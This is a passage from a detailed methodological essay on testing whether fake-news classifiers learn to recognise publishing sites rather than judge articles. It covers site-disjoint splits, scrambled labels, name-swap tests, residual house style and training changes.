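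The size of the sites probably contributes to the variation too. If a model gets most of a large site's articles wrong, that site can lower the score for a whole split. When Zhou and colleagues gave each test site the label that RoBERTa predicted for most of its articles, some sites with more than 1,000 articles got the wrong label. The precision of the result therefore depends more on the number of test sites than on the number of articles. With five splits and a standard deviation of 11.91, the average has a standard error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to show a 16-point drop but not to rank two models with similar scores.

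### Site-disjoint results on masked text

A random split can still overstate a model's performance after site names are removed. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, deleted about 4,100 words and phrases that named news sites before training any models. On NELA-GT-2018, a neural network that used word frequencies had an AUC of 0.97 on random splits. When they held out a random tenth of the sites, the AUC fell to 0.72. They suspect that the model had learned other characteristics of particular sites.

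Another of their models used only features such as readability, sentiment and punctuation, and its AUC fell less, from 0.80 to 0.73. Bozarth and Budak suggest that such features depend less on the quirks of one site. But these figures come from a different collection than NELA-GT-2018. It has 1,390 sites with a median of 13 articles each, while NELA-GT-2018 has 130 sites with a median of about 1,120. Any model would have had less chance to learn individual sites from so few articles, so the collection may explain some of the difference.

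Verhoeven and colleagues used their masked dataset to test models on new sites, separately for each of its six years. They reserved the sites with the fewest articles for testing, adding sites until the test set held about 20% of all articles. Their transformer had an average MCC of 0.48 on new articles from the training sites and 0.37 on articles from the reserved sites, a drop of 0.11. If the classes are balanced and the model makes errors equally often in both, MCC equals twice the accuracy, minus 1. Zhou and colleagues' drop in accuracy would then correspond to a fall in MCC from about 0.94 to 0.61, which is three times as large.

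The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that masking caused the smaller drop. Verhoeven and colleagues trained on more sites. They also kept most of their transformer's weights fixed, which limited what it could learn about any one site.

Their choice of small sites for the test set also makes the drop harder to interpret. Bozarth and Budak found that four of their five classifiers wrongly flagged articles from small reliable sites more often than from large ones. None of those sites was in the training data, so small sites may be harder to classify even when the classifier has seen none of the sites before. Some of the fall from 0.48 to 0.37 could therefore come from the sites' size. Choosing the test sites at random would avoid this problem.

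The number of training sites made a much bigger difference. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the most prolific site in each of MBFC's classes and kept the same test set. The training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles, but the gap in MCC between familiar and new sites grew from about 0.1 to 0.5. With the top two or three sites per class, the gap narrowed again.

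A model trained on one site per class can't distinguish the features of the class from those of the site, however many articles it is trained on. The ISOT dataset has this problem because all its reliable articles come from Reuters. A team with a fixed budget should therefore add new sites before collecting more articles from the ones it already has.

### How a site-disjoint split can mislead

A drop in score can look worse than it is if the new split changes the class balance. Verma split ISOT by topic, which reduced the share of fake articles in the test set from 46% to 12%. The best word-weight model's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. After he removed real articles at random to restore the old proportions, F1 was 0.94, so most of the apparent loss came from the class balance. A site-disjoint split can cause the same problem, because moving one large site changes the proportions.

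A split by date can't replace a split by site, because the same sites appear in both the training and test sets. Verma also trained on ISOT's earlier articles and tested on its later ones. With the class balance restored, the F1 was 0.99, the same as on the random split.

A small drop can also be misleading, as the template model shows. If a team puts a random fifth of the 400 sites in the test set, each owner still has about 16 sites in the training set. The template model gets every label right, even though no site is in both sets, because the test sites use templates it learned in training. To detect this, the team has to put all of each owner's sites in the same set. The test set then contains only unfamiliar templates, and the model's accuracy falls to chance.

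Verhoeven and colleagues ran another version of the test that keeps the test articles the same. They trained 15 models on articles from 2021, leaving each site out of the training data for five of them. For each site's articles, they compared confidence in the correct label between models that had trained on that site and models that hadn't. The difference was small for most sites. Most of the significant changes were drops in confidence on articles from large reliable sites, including the BBC and CBS News.

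This method shows which sites a model depends on, and differences between test sets can't affect the result. But Verhoeven and colleagues always kept similar sites in the training data, so a small difference may mean either that the model judged the articles or that it had learned to recognise a similar site.

### Giving sites arbitrary labels

In a scrambled-label test, a team shuffles the ratings among the sites. Each site still has one label for all its articles, but the label no longer reflects the site's reliability. The team trains a new model on these labels and tests it on a random split. An article's content can now help only by revealing its site, so a high score shows that the model can recognise sites.

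The test has to shuffle labels by site, so that all articles from a site get the same new label. If a team shuffles labels article by article, the site no longer predicts the label, and every model should fall to chance. Verma shuffled the ISOT labels article by article and got an AUC of 0.497. This helps catch mistakes in the testing code, but it can't detect whether a model recognizes sites.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa with the full text was 95.04% accurate on arbitrary labels and 96.94% accurate on the real ones. They conclude that their models bypass the real task and memorise which site is which. The result shows that RoBERTa could have reached almost its full score by memorising sites. It doesn't quite show that the model trained on real labels did so, because that model could also have used features that unreliable sites have in common.

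Features shared by sites with the same label seem to matter to the models that had only headlines. When the labels were arbitrary, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 85.22% to 74.37%, and logistic regression's from 77.45% to 66.29%, which removed about 40% of logistic regression's advantage over guessing. Real labels must be easier to learn because sites with the same label resemble each other, perhaps in their sensational wording, subjects or software. RoBERTa's 80.36% accuracy on new sites must also come from some kind of shared features, since it could not have memorised those sites.

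After masking, a score near 50% on balanced classes would mean that this model can no longer tell individual sites apart, but it wouldn't rule out the template model. Once the team shuffles the ratings, each owner has roughly ten sites with each label, so the template model can do no better than choose each owner's more common label, which is right about 59% of the time. A team might regard 59% as nearly a pass, although the same model gets 100% of the real labels right without judging any articles.

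The score also depends on which sites keep their real label by chance, as about half do in any shuffle. If these include the largest sites, features that predict real reliability will still help, and the score will exaggerate how much the model recognizes sites. Averaging over several shuffles reduces this problem. Zhou and colleagues report one score per model, without a measure of the spread.

### Training a model to name the site

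A site-identification test measures how much masked text still reveals about which site published it. Researchers replace the reliability labels with site names, train a model to predict the name from the masked article, and test it on new articles from the same sites.

Verhoeven and colleagues tested whether a model could name the site each masked article in misinfo-general came from. The model's MCC was 0.18. Its F1 was 0.14 when sites were weighted by their number of articles (micro F1), but only 0.04 when every site counted equally (macro F1), so it could name some of the largest sites but hardly any of the others. The researchers infer that their masking made sites hard to identify, and that site recognition can't fully explain how well their classifier predicts reliability.

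The second inference doesn't follow from these scores, because a classifier doesn't need to identify the exact site an article came from. The template model can only guess which of the owner's 20 sites published an article, so it names the right one 5% of the time, which is about as poor as a macro F1 of 0.04. But all 20 sites have the same label, so its reliability predictions are still perfect. Comparing the MCC of 0.18 for naming sites with the 0.46 for predicting reliability doesn't support the inference either, because choosing among hundreds of sites is much harder than choosing between two labels.

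A fairer comparison would convert the predicted sites into reliability labels. For an article *x*, the team adds up the probabilities that the naming model gives to all the unreliable sites:

$$P(\text{unreliable} \mid x) = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{unreliable sites}} P(s \mid x)$$

A model that confuses two unreliable sites is then scored as correct, because both sites have the same label. If this score came close to the reliability classifier's, information about the site would be enough to explain the classifier's performance. That wouldn't prove the classifier used a shortcut, because an article's content is also a clue to its site. An article about a miracle cure, for example, probably comes from a site that publishes many such articles. Verhoeven and colleagues report only the scores for naming individual sites.

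Their model also had limited capacity to learn because most of the transformer's weights were fixed. They used the same setup to predict reliability, so the test is reasonable evidence about that classifier. A transformer with all its weights free to change might identify many more sites from the same text, since Verhoeven and colleagues say that articles from one publisher still tend to share distinctive bylines, attribution messages or donation requests.

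Another of their results suggests that the reliability classifier did learn about individual sites. After they adjusted for other features such as political leaning, each tenfold increase in a site's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct prediction for that site by 1.91. A model that recognises sites would be expected to show this pattern, but large sites may also be easier to classify for reasons the adjustment missed.

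The naming test is more useful for finding leaks than for ruling them out. If a model correctly identifies one site most of the time, that site's masked articles still contain some clue to their source, and a researcher can read a few dozen of them to find it.

### Swapping one site's name for another's

In the swap test, the team changes the site's name in each article, leaves everything else alone, and counts how many predictions change. Unlike the other tests, it directly measures how the name affects a trained model. No one seems to have published it in this form for a fake-news classifier, though several studies come close.

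Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used news about 3,855 events from the aggregator AllSides. For each event, they gave a language model three articles, one each from a left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning source, and had it choose one. When they swapped the source labels between the articles, the choices shifted noticeably. Larger models mostly favoured articles with left-leaning or centrist labels, even when the text came from a right-leaning source. However, the models were choosing between articles rather than predicting reliability.

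Two other studies are closer in what they measure but swap different names:

- *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far language models agreed with a statement. They agreed less with the same statements about public health when the prompt attributed them to someone from China.
- *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022) counted changed predictions after replacing names in political statements to reverse the party. Most predictions stayed the same.

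Xiao and Mayer instead kept the site the same and changed whether articles were true. They took 100 true articles each from Reuters and the New York Times and edited half of each set to make them false. The classifier's accuracy on both edited sets was about 50%, no better than guessing. Its errors also depended on the site. It labeled 73.5% of the false New York Times articles true, but only 2% of the false Reuters ones.

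They also report that it labeled every remaining true Reuters article false. That is hard to reconcile with the unedited set, where it labeled about 73% of the Reuters articles correctly, so the exact size of the difference between the sites is doubtful. The accuracy on the edited sets is still good evidence that the classifier couldn't detect falsehoods when it couldn't use the site as a clue.

### A swap test for a fake-news classifier

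*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of shopping, hotel and research-paper searches, has the best design to borrow. It paired items that met a user's requirements equally well, one from a website that a language model favoured and one from a website it avoided. The model chose between them with the original website names and again with the names swapped, in both orders each time. Each item appeared equally often with each name and in each position, so a preference for an item's content or position would cancel out. All 12 models chose items more often under the favoured name, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

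A classifier rates one article at a time, so position doesn't matter, but the same balancing works for names:

1. Choose equal numbers of test articles from reliable and unreliable sites that are in the training data.
2. Find every mention of the article's own site, including its handles and web addresses, and turn each one into a blank.
3. Fill the blanks with the original name, then with the name of another site that has the same rating, and then with the name of a site that has the opposite rating.
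4. Run the classifier on all three versions and record both its labels and its scores.

The version with a name from the same class is the control. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 articles from reliable sites "reliable". 20 of them change to "unreliable" when the site's name is replaced with that of another reliable site, and 170 change when it is replaced with that of an unreliable site. Those 20 changes come from disturbing the text, so the rating associated with the name accounts for about 150, or 15% of the articles. The scores matter too, because a name that raises an article's "unreliable" score from 0.05 to 0.40 has had a large effect even though the label is still "reliable".

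The swap has to cover every form of the name. Khan and colleagues found that one small language model preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when they used its name, but in only 53% when they used its X handle. If the classifier also takes the web address as input, the domain name must change too. When Song and colleagues hid all website names and then restored only the address, more than 80% of the effect returned in nine of eleven models.

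Some articles are unsuitable for testing by changing the site's name because the name is part of the story. If the Daily Beacon reports that someone is suing it, changing the name makes a true article false, and the model's prediction arguably should change.

If few predictions change, the classifier doesn't depend much on the name, but it may still depend on the site. If an article has the Harbor Ledger's name but the Daily Beacon's footer, the footer may be enough to keep the prediction the same. The template model doesn't use names, so none of its predictions would change.

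### What order to run the tests in

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because a leak that they reveal will change the data for the more expensive ones.

1. **Check the masking program without a model.** Swap the names in a few hundred raw articles, change the host names to match, and mask both versions. The masked texts should be identical. A difference reveals a replacement error, such as a missed possessive, but this check can't find a nickname that nobody listed.
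2. **Run the swap test on a classifier trained on unmasked text.** This shows how much the names matter in the first place, and takes no further training.
3. **Run the scrambled-label test on unmasked and masked text.** If the masked score is still well above chance, train a model to name the site, read the articles from the sites that it names most easily, and improve the masking rules.
4. **Compare masked and unmasked text on the same site-disjoint splits.** Use at least five splits, keep each owner's sites together, and keep the class proportions the same. On each split, train one model on masked text and one on unmasked text, and test each on the same kind of text that it was trained on.

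Using the same splits matters because accuracy varies so much with the choice of test sites. Here are invented accuracy figures for five splits:

| Split | Unmasked | Masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 61% | +3 |
| 2 | 75% | 79% | +4 |
| 3 | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| 4 | 88% | 91% | +3 |
| 5 | 92% | 94% | +2 |
| Average | 79.0% | 81.8% | +2.8 |

The unmasked scores have a standard deviation of about 13 points, but the differences between masked and unmasked scores on the same split vary by less than 1 point, so the small benefit of masking is clear. A team that tested the unmasked model on split 5 and the masked model on split 1 would have concluded that masking lowered the score by 31 points.

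Masking may well improve scores on new sites only slightly, even if the unmasked model relied heavily on site names. A new site's name rarely occurs in the training articles, so the model has learned little about it, and deleting it from the test articles changes little. Masking raises the score on new sites only if training without names makes the model rely more on features that also work there. If the model relies more on footers and house style instead, it may do worse on a random split and no better on new sites.

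## What identifies a site after its name is gone

A masking program replaces only the text that its lists and rules cover, and most of a site's habits are too small or too numerous to list. Suppose the Daily Beacon and the Harbor Ledger both report the date of the bridge work, and a program masks every name correctly:

`Bridge work will start in June, mayor tells SITE`

`MAYOR SETS DATE: Mill Street Bridge Work To Begin In June`

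If one site always opens its headlines with a phrase in capitals and another never does, a model can tell the two sites apart from any headline, even when both sites' headlines are accurate. House style consists of many such habits, including how a site introduces quotations, how long its sentences are and whether it gives the day of the week. Someone would have to rewrite every article to remove them all.

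A site's choice of topics also remains after its name is masked. In *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, Przybyła (2020) grouped 103,219 pages from 223 websites by topic. Unreliable sites published far more about immigration, health and comparisons of Donald Trump with his predecessor, while reliable sites published more about sport and cinema. A program would have to remove most of an article to hide its topic.

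### What is left in ISOT after cleaning

Even after Verma removed the source tag and the duplicates from ISOT, his logistic regression model had an F1 of 0.9814. To find out whether a few remaining words explained the high score, he ranked single words by their weight in the model, deleted the top ones from its vocabulary along with any two-word phrases that contained them, and measured F1 again:

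| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

Deleting the words widened the gap between the model's score and a perfect 1 about fourfold. But the model still did very well without them, and no masking list would include a thousand ordinary words such as "said", "just" and "watch".

The model also needed little training data. With 135 articles its F1 was 0.68, but with 543, or 2% of the training set, it reached 0.933. A program can't learn much about which political claims are true from a few hundred articles, but it can learn how a news agency writes. Vocabulary size hardly mattered. A model limited to 5,000 terms scored 0.9835, slightly more than one with 50,000.

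Verma concludes that the remaining signal is editorial style, but his experiments can't separate style from topic. The twenty words with the largest weights include "just" and "like", which suggest an informal style, but also "obama", "hillary" and "minister", which reflect the articles' topics.

*Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (Hoy and Koulouri, 2022) provides better evidence about style. It describes each article with 34 measurements that reveal little about its topic, such as the number of commas, the number of long words and the percentage of personal pronouns. The best model was 95% accurate on ISOT with these measurements alone. However, the study used the raw text, in which "(Reuters) -" adds a pair of brackets and a dash to nearly every real article, so some of this accuracy may come from the dateline.

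### Testing on new topics

Verma split ISOT by its subject field to test whether the remaining signal would help with other subjects. The training articles came from Reuters' politics section and three of the fake-news subjects ("News", "politics" and "left-news"). The test articles came from Reuters' world news and the other three fake-news subjects ("Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east").

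Most of the resulting fall in F1 came from the change in class balance. Working back from his figures, the new test set has about 1,310 fake articles and 9,710 real ones. The model correctly flagged about 1,250 of the fake articles and wrongly flagged about 530 of the real ones, so its precision was 0.70. With the old class balance, in which 46% of the articles were fake, the same number of fake articles would be matched with only about 1,530 real ones. If the model wrongly flagged the same share of real articles, it would make about 84 false flags, and its precision would be 0.94.

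Restoring the balance doesn't remove the whole loss, though. The model wrongly flagged about 0.6% of real articles on the random split and 5.5% on the new topics, and this rate doesn't depend on how many fake articles are in the test set. Verma ran the same test on DistilBERT, the small transformer that Hagar used to sort news by topic. In the table, DistilBERT's figures are averages over five training runs:

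| | Word weights, random split | Word weights, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9992 | 0.2575 |
| F1, old class balance | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9992 | 0.6858 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8610 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9457 |

Average precision, like AUC, measures how well a model ranks the articles, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff for calling an article fake. It is the average of the precision values at each fake article's place in the ranking, counted from the highest score down.

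Average precision depends on class balance. A random ranking scores about the share of fake articles, which is 0.46 on the random split and 0.12 on the new topics. Some of the word-weight model's 5.2-point fall in average precision may therefore come from the change in balance. Verma treats the fall as the real loss of discrimination because he considers the measure immune to class balance. AUC, which class balance doesn't affect, fell by only 1.2 points, so the model did lose some ability to tell fake articles from real ones, but less than he suggests.

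DistilBERT lost more on every measure in the table. In the run that Verma reports in detail, it classified more than three quarters of Reuters' world news as fake. It still ranked most fake articles above most real ones, and with the best possible cutoff its F1 would have averaged 0.80. But finding that cutoff requires labeled articles on the new topics, which a team using the classifier wouldn't have.

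Verma argues that a more powerful model just learns the publishers' traits more precisely. This is plausible but incomplete. Reuters wrote all the real articles in both the training and test sets, so a model that recognised Reuters' style on any subject would have classified its world news correctly. DistilBERT must have learned something narrower, perhaps how Reuters writes about American politics. Fake articles on different subjects may also come from different sites, so the test probably changes more than the topic.

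The validation set would not have revealed the problem, because it came from the training topics. DistilBERT's validation F1 averaged 0.9999, slightly higher than on the random split.

### Testing on other datasets

Verma also trained the models on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, which PolitiFact had checked individually. He counted statements rated "barely true" or worse as fake. The AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the best word-weight model and 0.57 for DistilBERT, where guessing would give 0.50. None of the models was as accurate as calling every statement real, which would be right 56% of the time.

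He calls this the decisive test, but LIAR differs from ISOT in more than its sources. LIAR contains claims rather than news reports, and they average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT's articles. They have no headline, quotations or paragraphs. A classifier that had learned to detect weak sourcing in articles would have no sourcing to assess in a single sentence, so it might also score near 0.50. The result shows that models trained on ISOT can't check claims, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on articles from other sites.

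Hoy and Koulouri's comparison is closer because they tested on full political articles from roughly the same period. Their ISOT models averaged 95% accuracy on new ISOT articles but only 52% across three other collections. One of these collections may have its labels reversed. Models trained on it were right only 36% of the time on other collections, and the words that most often pointed to "fake" included "Mr", "Ms" and "York", which look like traces of the New York Times. If the labels are reversed, the ISOT models' true average may be somewhat higher than 52%. But Kishi and colleagues' ISOT model also did very badly on other collections of articles, so LIAR's short claims probably don't explain the whole failure.

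### False articles in a trusted site's style

These tests all change the style and topics along with the articles. Xiao and Mayer avoided this by editing articles instead. They used a neural network that Nasir and colleagues published in 2021. Trained on ISOT, it was 99.5% accurate on that dataset, and 98.7% after they removed the place names and "(Reuters)" tags from the datelines. On FA-KES, a set of 804 articles about the Syrian war, it was 52% accurate, slightly worse than calling every article true.

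They suspected that it had learned Reuters' house style, so they edited half of their Reuters and New York Times articles to be false. The articles were excerpts of 100 to 300 words from May 2023, on subjects from politics to entertainment. The edits changed names, negated verbs and altered statistics, but kept the tone and structure. For example, a report that China's factory activity had contracted was changed to describe an expansion.

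These are the results for the New York Times:

| New York Times articles | Share the classifier labeled true |
|---|---|
| All 100, before editing | 67% |
| The half made false | 74% |
| The half left unchanged | 71% |

The classifier accepted false articles about as often as true ones. Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *USENIX Security '25 Artifact Appendix*, make the stronger claim that changing an article's meaning without changing its style did not change its classification. The New York Times figures fit that claim, though similar totals don't prove that each article kept its label. The Reuters figures don't fit the claim, and they are hard to reconcile with each other.

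The classifier's failure to detect the false articles doesn't prove that it relied on house style. No program could determine from the text alone whether China's factory activity had risen or fallen, so a classifier that didn't use house style would probably have failed too. Xiao and Mayer also didn't test which features of style the classifier used.

Another of their tests complicates the explanation. They had ChatGPT write 250 fictional news stories in the style of Reuters, and the classifier correctly labeled 94% of them fake. If it labeled anything that sounded like Reuters real, it should have labeled these stories real too. Either ChatGPT's imitation lacked the details that the classifier relied on, or the stories had some other trait that the classifier associated with fake news.

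### Przybyła's case for style

Relying on style isn't necessarily a fault in a classifier. Przybyła argues that many fake-news sites are run to get attention quickly, for money or political influence, and don't need a lasting relationship with readers, so they tend to use informal, sensational and emotional language. On this view, the style has the same cause as the unreliability, so it should also appear on sites outside the training data. He was replying to a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues, who had argued that style alone could not identify fake news accurately.

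His collection has 205 unreliable sites from a PolitiFact list and 18 reliable ones that a Pew Research Center survey had found more people trusted than distrusted. Each page has its site's label. To keep the classifier from learning names and topics, he gave it no individual words. Its features were:

- the number of sentences and the average length of sentences and words
- the share of words in capitals, in lower case or with a capital first letter
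- the frequency of parts of speech, alone and in sequences of two or three, such as an adjective followed by a noun
- the share of words in each of 182 dictionary categories.

The categories came from an existing dictionary of 8,640 words, which he expanded to 34,293 by adding words that occur in similar contexts. This brought the total to 39,235 features. He discarded at least 95% of them because their presence in a page correlated weakly with its label, and trained a logistic regression model on the rest.

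He also built a neural network that scores each sentence separately and averages the results, so that one sentence containing the site's name can't determine the label by itself. For comparison, he trained a model on the frequencies of words and short phrases, and fine-tuned BERT. He tested all four on new pages from familiar sites, on new topics and on new sites. Always guessing "unreliable" would be 51% accurate.

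| Model | New pages | New topics | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style features | 92.74% | 91.73% | 80.97% |
| Sentence-averaging network | 89.94% | 89.21% | 82.50% |
| Word and phrase frequencies | 99.13% | 98.86% | 70.78% |
| BERT | 99.76% | 99.65% | 79.60% |

The style model beat guessing by about 42 points on new pages and about 30 on new sites. The word-frequency model's advantage fell from 48 points to 20, so a larger share of what the style model learned applied to other sites. When Przybyła looked at a sample article, the words that counted most against it in the style model included "idiots" and "outrage", while the word-frequency model relied on names such as "Barack Obama".

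However, the table doesn't show that style features are better than BERT. The difference on new sites is 1.4 points, and each of the five test groups has only about four of the 18 reliable sites, so a different grouping might well put BERT ahead.

New topics made almost no difference here, unlike in Verma's test. One likely reason is that Przybyła held out about a fifth of the topics at a time and left every site in the training data, so the models had trained on each site's writing about many other subjects. A test on new topics therefore can't replace a test on new sites.

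### Telling a general style from the habits of particular sites

The style model still lost 12 points on new sites. Przybyła's simplest explanation is that it had partly learned individual sites' styles. Another is that his text extraction sometimes left in standard page elements, such as invitations to share or comment. The model received the grammar of these elements as sequences of parts of speech, though not their words.

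Even the 30 points that carried over could come from detecting professional editing rather than unreliability. The reliable sites are large, established news organisations, and the unreliable ones are mostly small and short-lived. A model that relied on editing quality would also work on new sites of the same two kinds, but it would misclassify a carefully edited site that publishes falsehoods or an honest site run by amateurs. Przybyła expects that more misleading sites may come to match real news in quality and style. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, point out that language models let people imitate a trusted site's style quickly.

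The results are harder to interpret because each article is given its site's label. One of the unreliable sites that the style model rated most favourably was The Times Mexico, which posed as a branch of The Times. It mixed invented stories with articles copied from reputable sites, including one from Yahoo Finance. When the model rated a copied article as reliable, that counted as an error, although the model was arguably right.

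Testing on more sites would help rule out that a model has learned the habits of particular sites, provided the new sites have different owners and page templates. It would also help to include sober-looking unreliable sites and sensational but accurate ones, because a model that only detects professional editing would get both wrong. The topics should vary too. *Variation between Credible and Non-Credible News Across Topics* (2024) examines whether the stylistic differences between credible and non-credible news are the same in each topic, and warns that models may be sensitive to differences between genres.

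But if every label still comes from a site, even a perfect result on new sites would show only that unreliable sites share a style, not that their false articles differ in style from their accurate ones. Testing for that difference requires comparing articles within a site. Suppose site C from the earlier example has 200 false articles and 800 accurate ones. If a style model flags 90% of both groups, its flags reflect the site, or the kind of site, and don't help identify which of C's articles are false. If it flags 90% of the false articles and 30% of the accurate ones, its flags reflect a difference between the articles themselves. For this comparison, Verma suggests using articles that a site later corrected or retracted, and pairs of true and false articles from one site on the same topic.

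The nearest published test is in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (Hoy and Koulouri, 2025). Hoy and Koulouri trained models on about 21,000 NELA articles with site-level labels, then tested them on 5,355 fake and 798 true articles that people had shared on Facebook and fact-checkers had rated individually. Models that used style features and counts of advertisements and links did better on the Facebook articles than word-based models or a small language model. This suggests that a model can learn something from site-level labels that helps it classify individually checked articles. But if most of the fake articles came from unreliable sites and most of the true ones from reliable sites, a model that had learned only the style of unreliable sites would also do well on this test. The models were also given all the text on each page, so menus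 and other parts of the site's template could affect the style features.

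## Changes to data and training that go beyond masking

No masking list covers a site's whole house style, so researchers have also tried changing the training articles and the training objective. These methods can reduce a model's reliance on traces of the site that nobody has noticed.

### Capping the articles from each site

If one site supplies 40,000 of 100,000 training articles, a model can lower its loss a lot by learning that site's patterns. A cap limits how many articles each site contributes.

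*FakeFlow* (Ghanem, Ponzetto and colleagues, 2021) used at most 100 articles from each of 85 sites that three lists of rated websites labelled consistently, and gave each article its site's label. The totals don't quite fit this description, because 85 sites would supply at most 8,500 articles, but about 10,700 in the dataset seem to come from these sites.

Ghanem and colleagues don't compare capped and uncapped versions of the same data, so their results don't show whether the cap helped. Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, had individually checked the 689 fake test articles, but the 1,000 real ones came from the pool used for training. A model could therefore do well by recognising the real sites and calling everything else fake. The FakeFlow model, which follows emotional language through an article, had an F1 of 0.96 on this test. On TruthShades, an older dataset without the cap, its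 F1 was 0.96 on familiar sites and 0.68 on new ones.

Capping the number of training articles per site can't remove the shortcut, because one article per site is enough to build a lookup table of sites and their labels. But a cap does give a model less material for learning each site's habits. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the odds of a correct prediction rise with the number of training articles from a site. If that relation also held under a cap, cutting a site from 10,000 articles to 100 would divide those odds by about 3.6. The score on familiar sites should therefore fall, but it is an open question whether the score on new sites would rise.

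Capping each site at 100 articles would leave at most 48,800 of the 4.2 million articles in misinfo-general. A team could instead keep every article and give those from large sites less weight in the loss. This balances the sites, but the model still trains on thousands of examples of each large site's style.

### Choosing which sites to add

Verhoeven and colleagues found that training on more sites per class narrows the gap in performance between familiar and new sites. The kind of site also matters. When they left all conspiracy and pseudoscience sites out of training and tested on them, MCC barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.42, but it fell from 0.43 to 0.23 when they left out the sites that MBFC calls "questionable". Their explanation is that questionable sites imitate reliable ones, while conspiracy sites cover separate topics and are easier to spot. A team that already has a few conspiracy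 sites would probably gain more from adding unreliable sites that look like ordinary news.

*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) suggests varying the political orientation of the training sites as well. Its classifier uses an article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques. The classifier did about as well on new sources as on a random split, but worse on new political orientations. The political test differed from an easier one mainly in how it divided a few outlets, including Forbes and CBS News, between training and testing, so the drop may reflect those outlets as much as their politics.

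### Labels for individual articles

Article-level labels can break the link between site and label. In the earlier four-site example, 400 of the 4,000 articles are false, all of them on sites C and D. With article-level labels, the best rule based on the site alone would label every article reliable, which would be 90% accurate but catch no false articles. If a team then keeps the 400 false articles and matches each with an accurate one from the same site, knowing the site gives only 50% accuracy. A classifier can do better only by using differences between articles.

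Rating articles individually doesn't guarantee such a balance. *We Can Detect Your Bias* uses 34,737 articles that the aggregator AllSides rated individually as left, centre or right. Only 1,080 of them (3.11%) were rated differently from their outlet, so a model that only recognised the outlet could be right about 97% of the time.

Even a small set of article-level labels is useful for testing. With 400 test articles, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large failure.

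A small set of hand-labelled articles can also be better for training than a much larger set with site-level labels. A 2019 competition on detecting extremely one-sided news provided 754,000 articles labelled by site and 1,273 labelled by hand, some of which the organisers kept for testing. According to *We Can Detect Your Bias*, all the top systems did best when trained only on the hand-labelled articles. Those articles had the advantage of being labelled by the same process as the test set.

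Verhoeven and colleagues suggest training first on a large, varied set of site-labelled articles and then on a smaller set with better labels. They did not test this.

### Site labels compared with unlabelled text

Kishi and colleagues tested two ways to use a large site-labelled dataset alongside a small labelled one. The first gives each article its site's label. The second ignores the site labels and uses only the text, with virtual adversarial training (VAT).

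For each article, VAT finds the small change to the model's numerical representation of the text that would alter the prediction most, then adjusts the model so that the prediction stays the same despite that change. This needs no label because the aim is only to keep the prediction stable.

The small datasets were Kaggle (20,800 training articles), FakeNewsNet (15,000) and ISOT (40,415). Kishi and colleagues count ISOT among the datasets with article-level labels, although its labels follow its sites. The large dataset was NELA-GT-2019, from which they removed sites with mixed or missing ratings, leaving 407,970 training articles. They trained a BERT model on each small dataset alone, and then with NELA added in each of the two ways. These are averages of their F1 scores:

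| Training data | Tested on the same small dataset | Tested on the other small datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small dataset alone | 0.799 | 0.463 |
| Small dataset and NELA with site labels | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Small dataset and NELA text with VAT | 0.807 | 0.449 |
| NELA with site labels alone | | 0.744 |

When the test articles came from the same dataset as the labelled training articles, VAT did best, but it beat training on the small dataset alone by only 0.7 points. Site labels did far better on other datasets, adding 27 points. VAT helped slightly in four of the six tests on other datasets, but in another it lowered the Kaggle-trained model's score on ISOT from 0.816 to 0.616.

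Kishi and colleagues suggest that VAT can spread a model's existing bias to the unlabelled text. For example, if a model trained on ISOT labels any text that doesn't sound like Reuters as fake, VAT will make it do so more consistently.

The last row of the table suggests that the gain on other datasets came from NELA alone. Adding a small dataset to NELA slightly lowered the average, from 0.744 to 0.733. A model trained on NELA even scored higher on Kaggle's test set than one trained on Kaggle's own articles (0.671 versus 0.631). The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on many sites than for combining two kinds of label.

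The result also doesn't show that the model learned to judge articles. Kishi and colleagues describe no masking, so the model may have recognised sites that appear in both NELA and the test sets. When they tested the NELA model on the 2020 edition, its F1 fell from 0.787 to 0.613. That edition covers 519 sources instead of 261, so many were probably new to the model. But the share of articles labelled fake also rose from 22% to 52%, which alone could have changed the score.

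### Training a model to hide the site

Another form of adversarial training, unrelated to VAT, penalises a model for keeping information about the site. *We Can Detect Your Bias* adapted this method from image recognition and used it to predict the political leaning of articles from unfamiliar outlets.

The masked articles still contained a lot of information about the outlet. When the researchers trained BERT to identify which of 73 outlets had published a masked article, it was right 80.12% of the time, compared with 10.21% for always guessing the most common outlet. This is a much better result than Verhoeven and colleagues got when they used a model to identify sites in misinfo-general, possibly because the BERT classifier had fewer outlets to choose from and all its weights were trained.

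Adversarial training works as follows:

1. The model's shared layers turn an article into a list of numbers.
2. One output uses this list to predict the label.
3. A second output uses the same list to predict the site.
4. Training adjusts each output to make its own predictions more accurate.
5. Training adjusts the shared layers to make the label easier to predict and the site harder.

The combined loss is

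$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_y^i(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_m^i(\theta_f, \theta_m)$$

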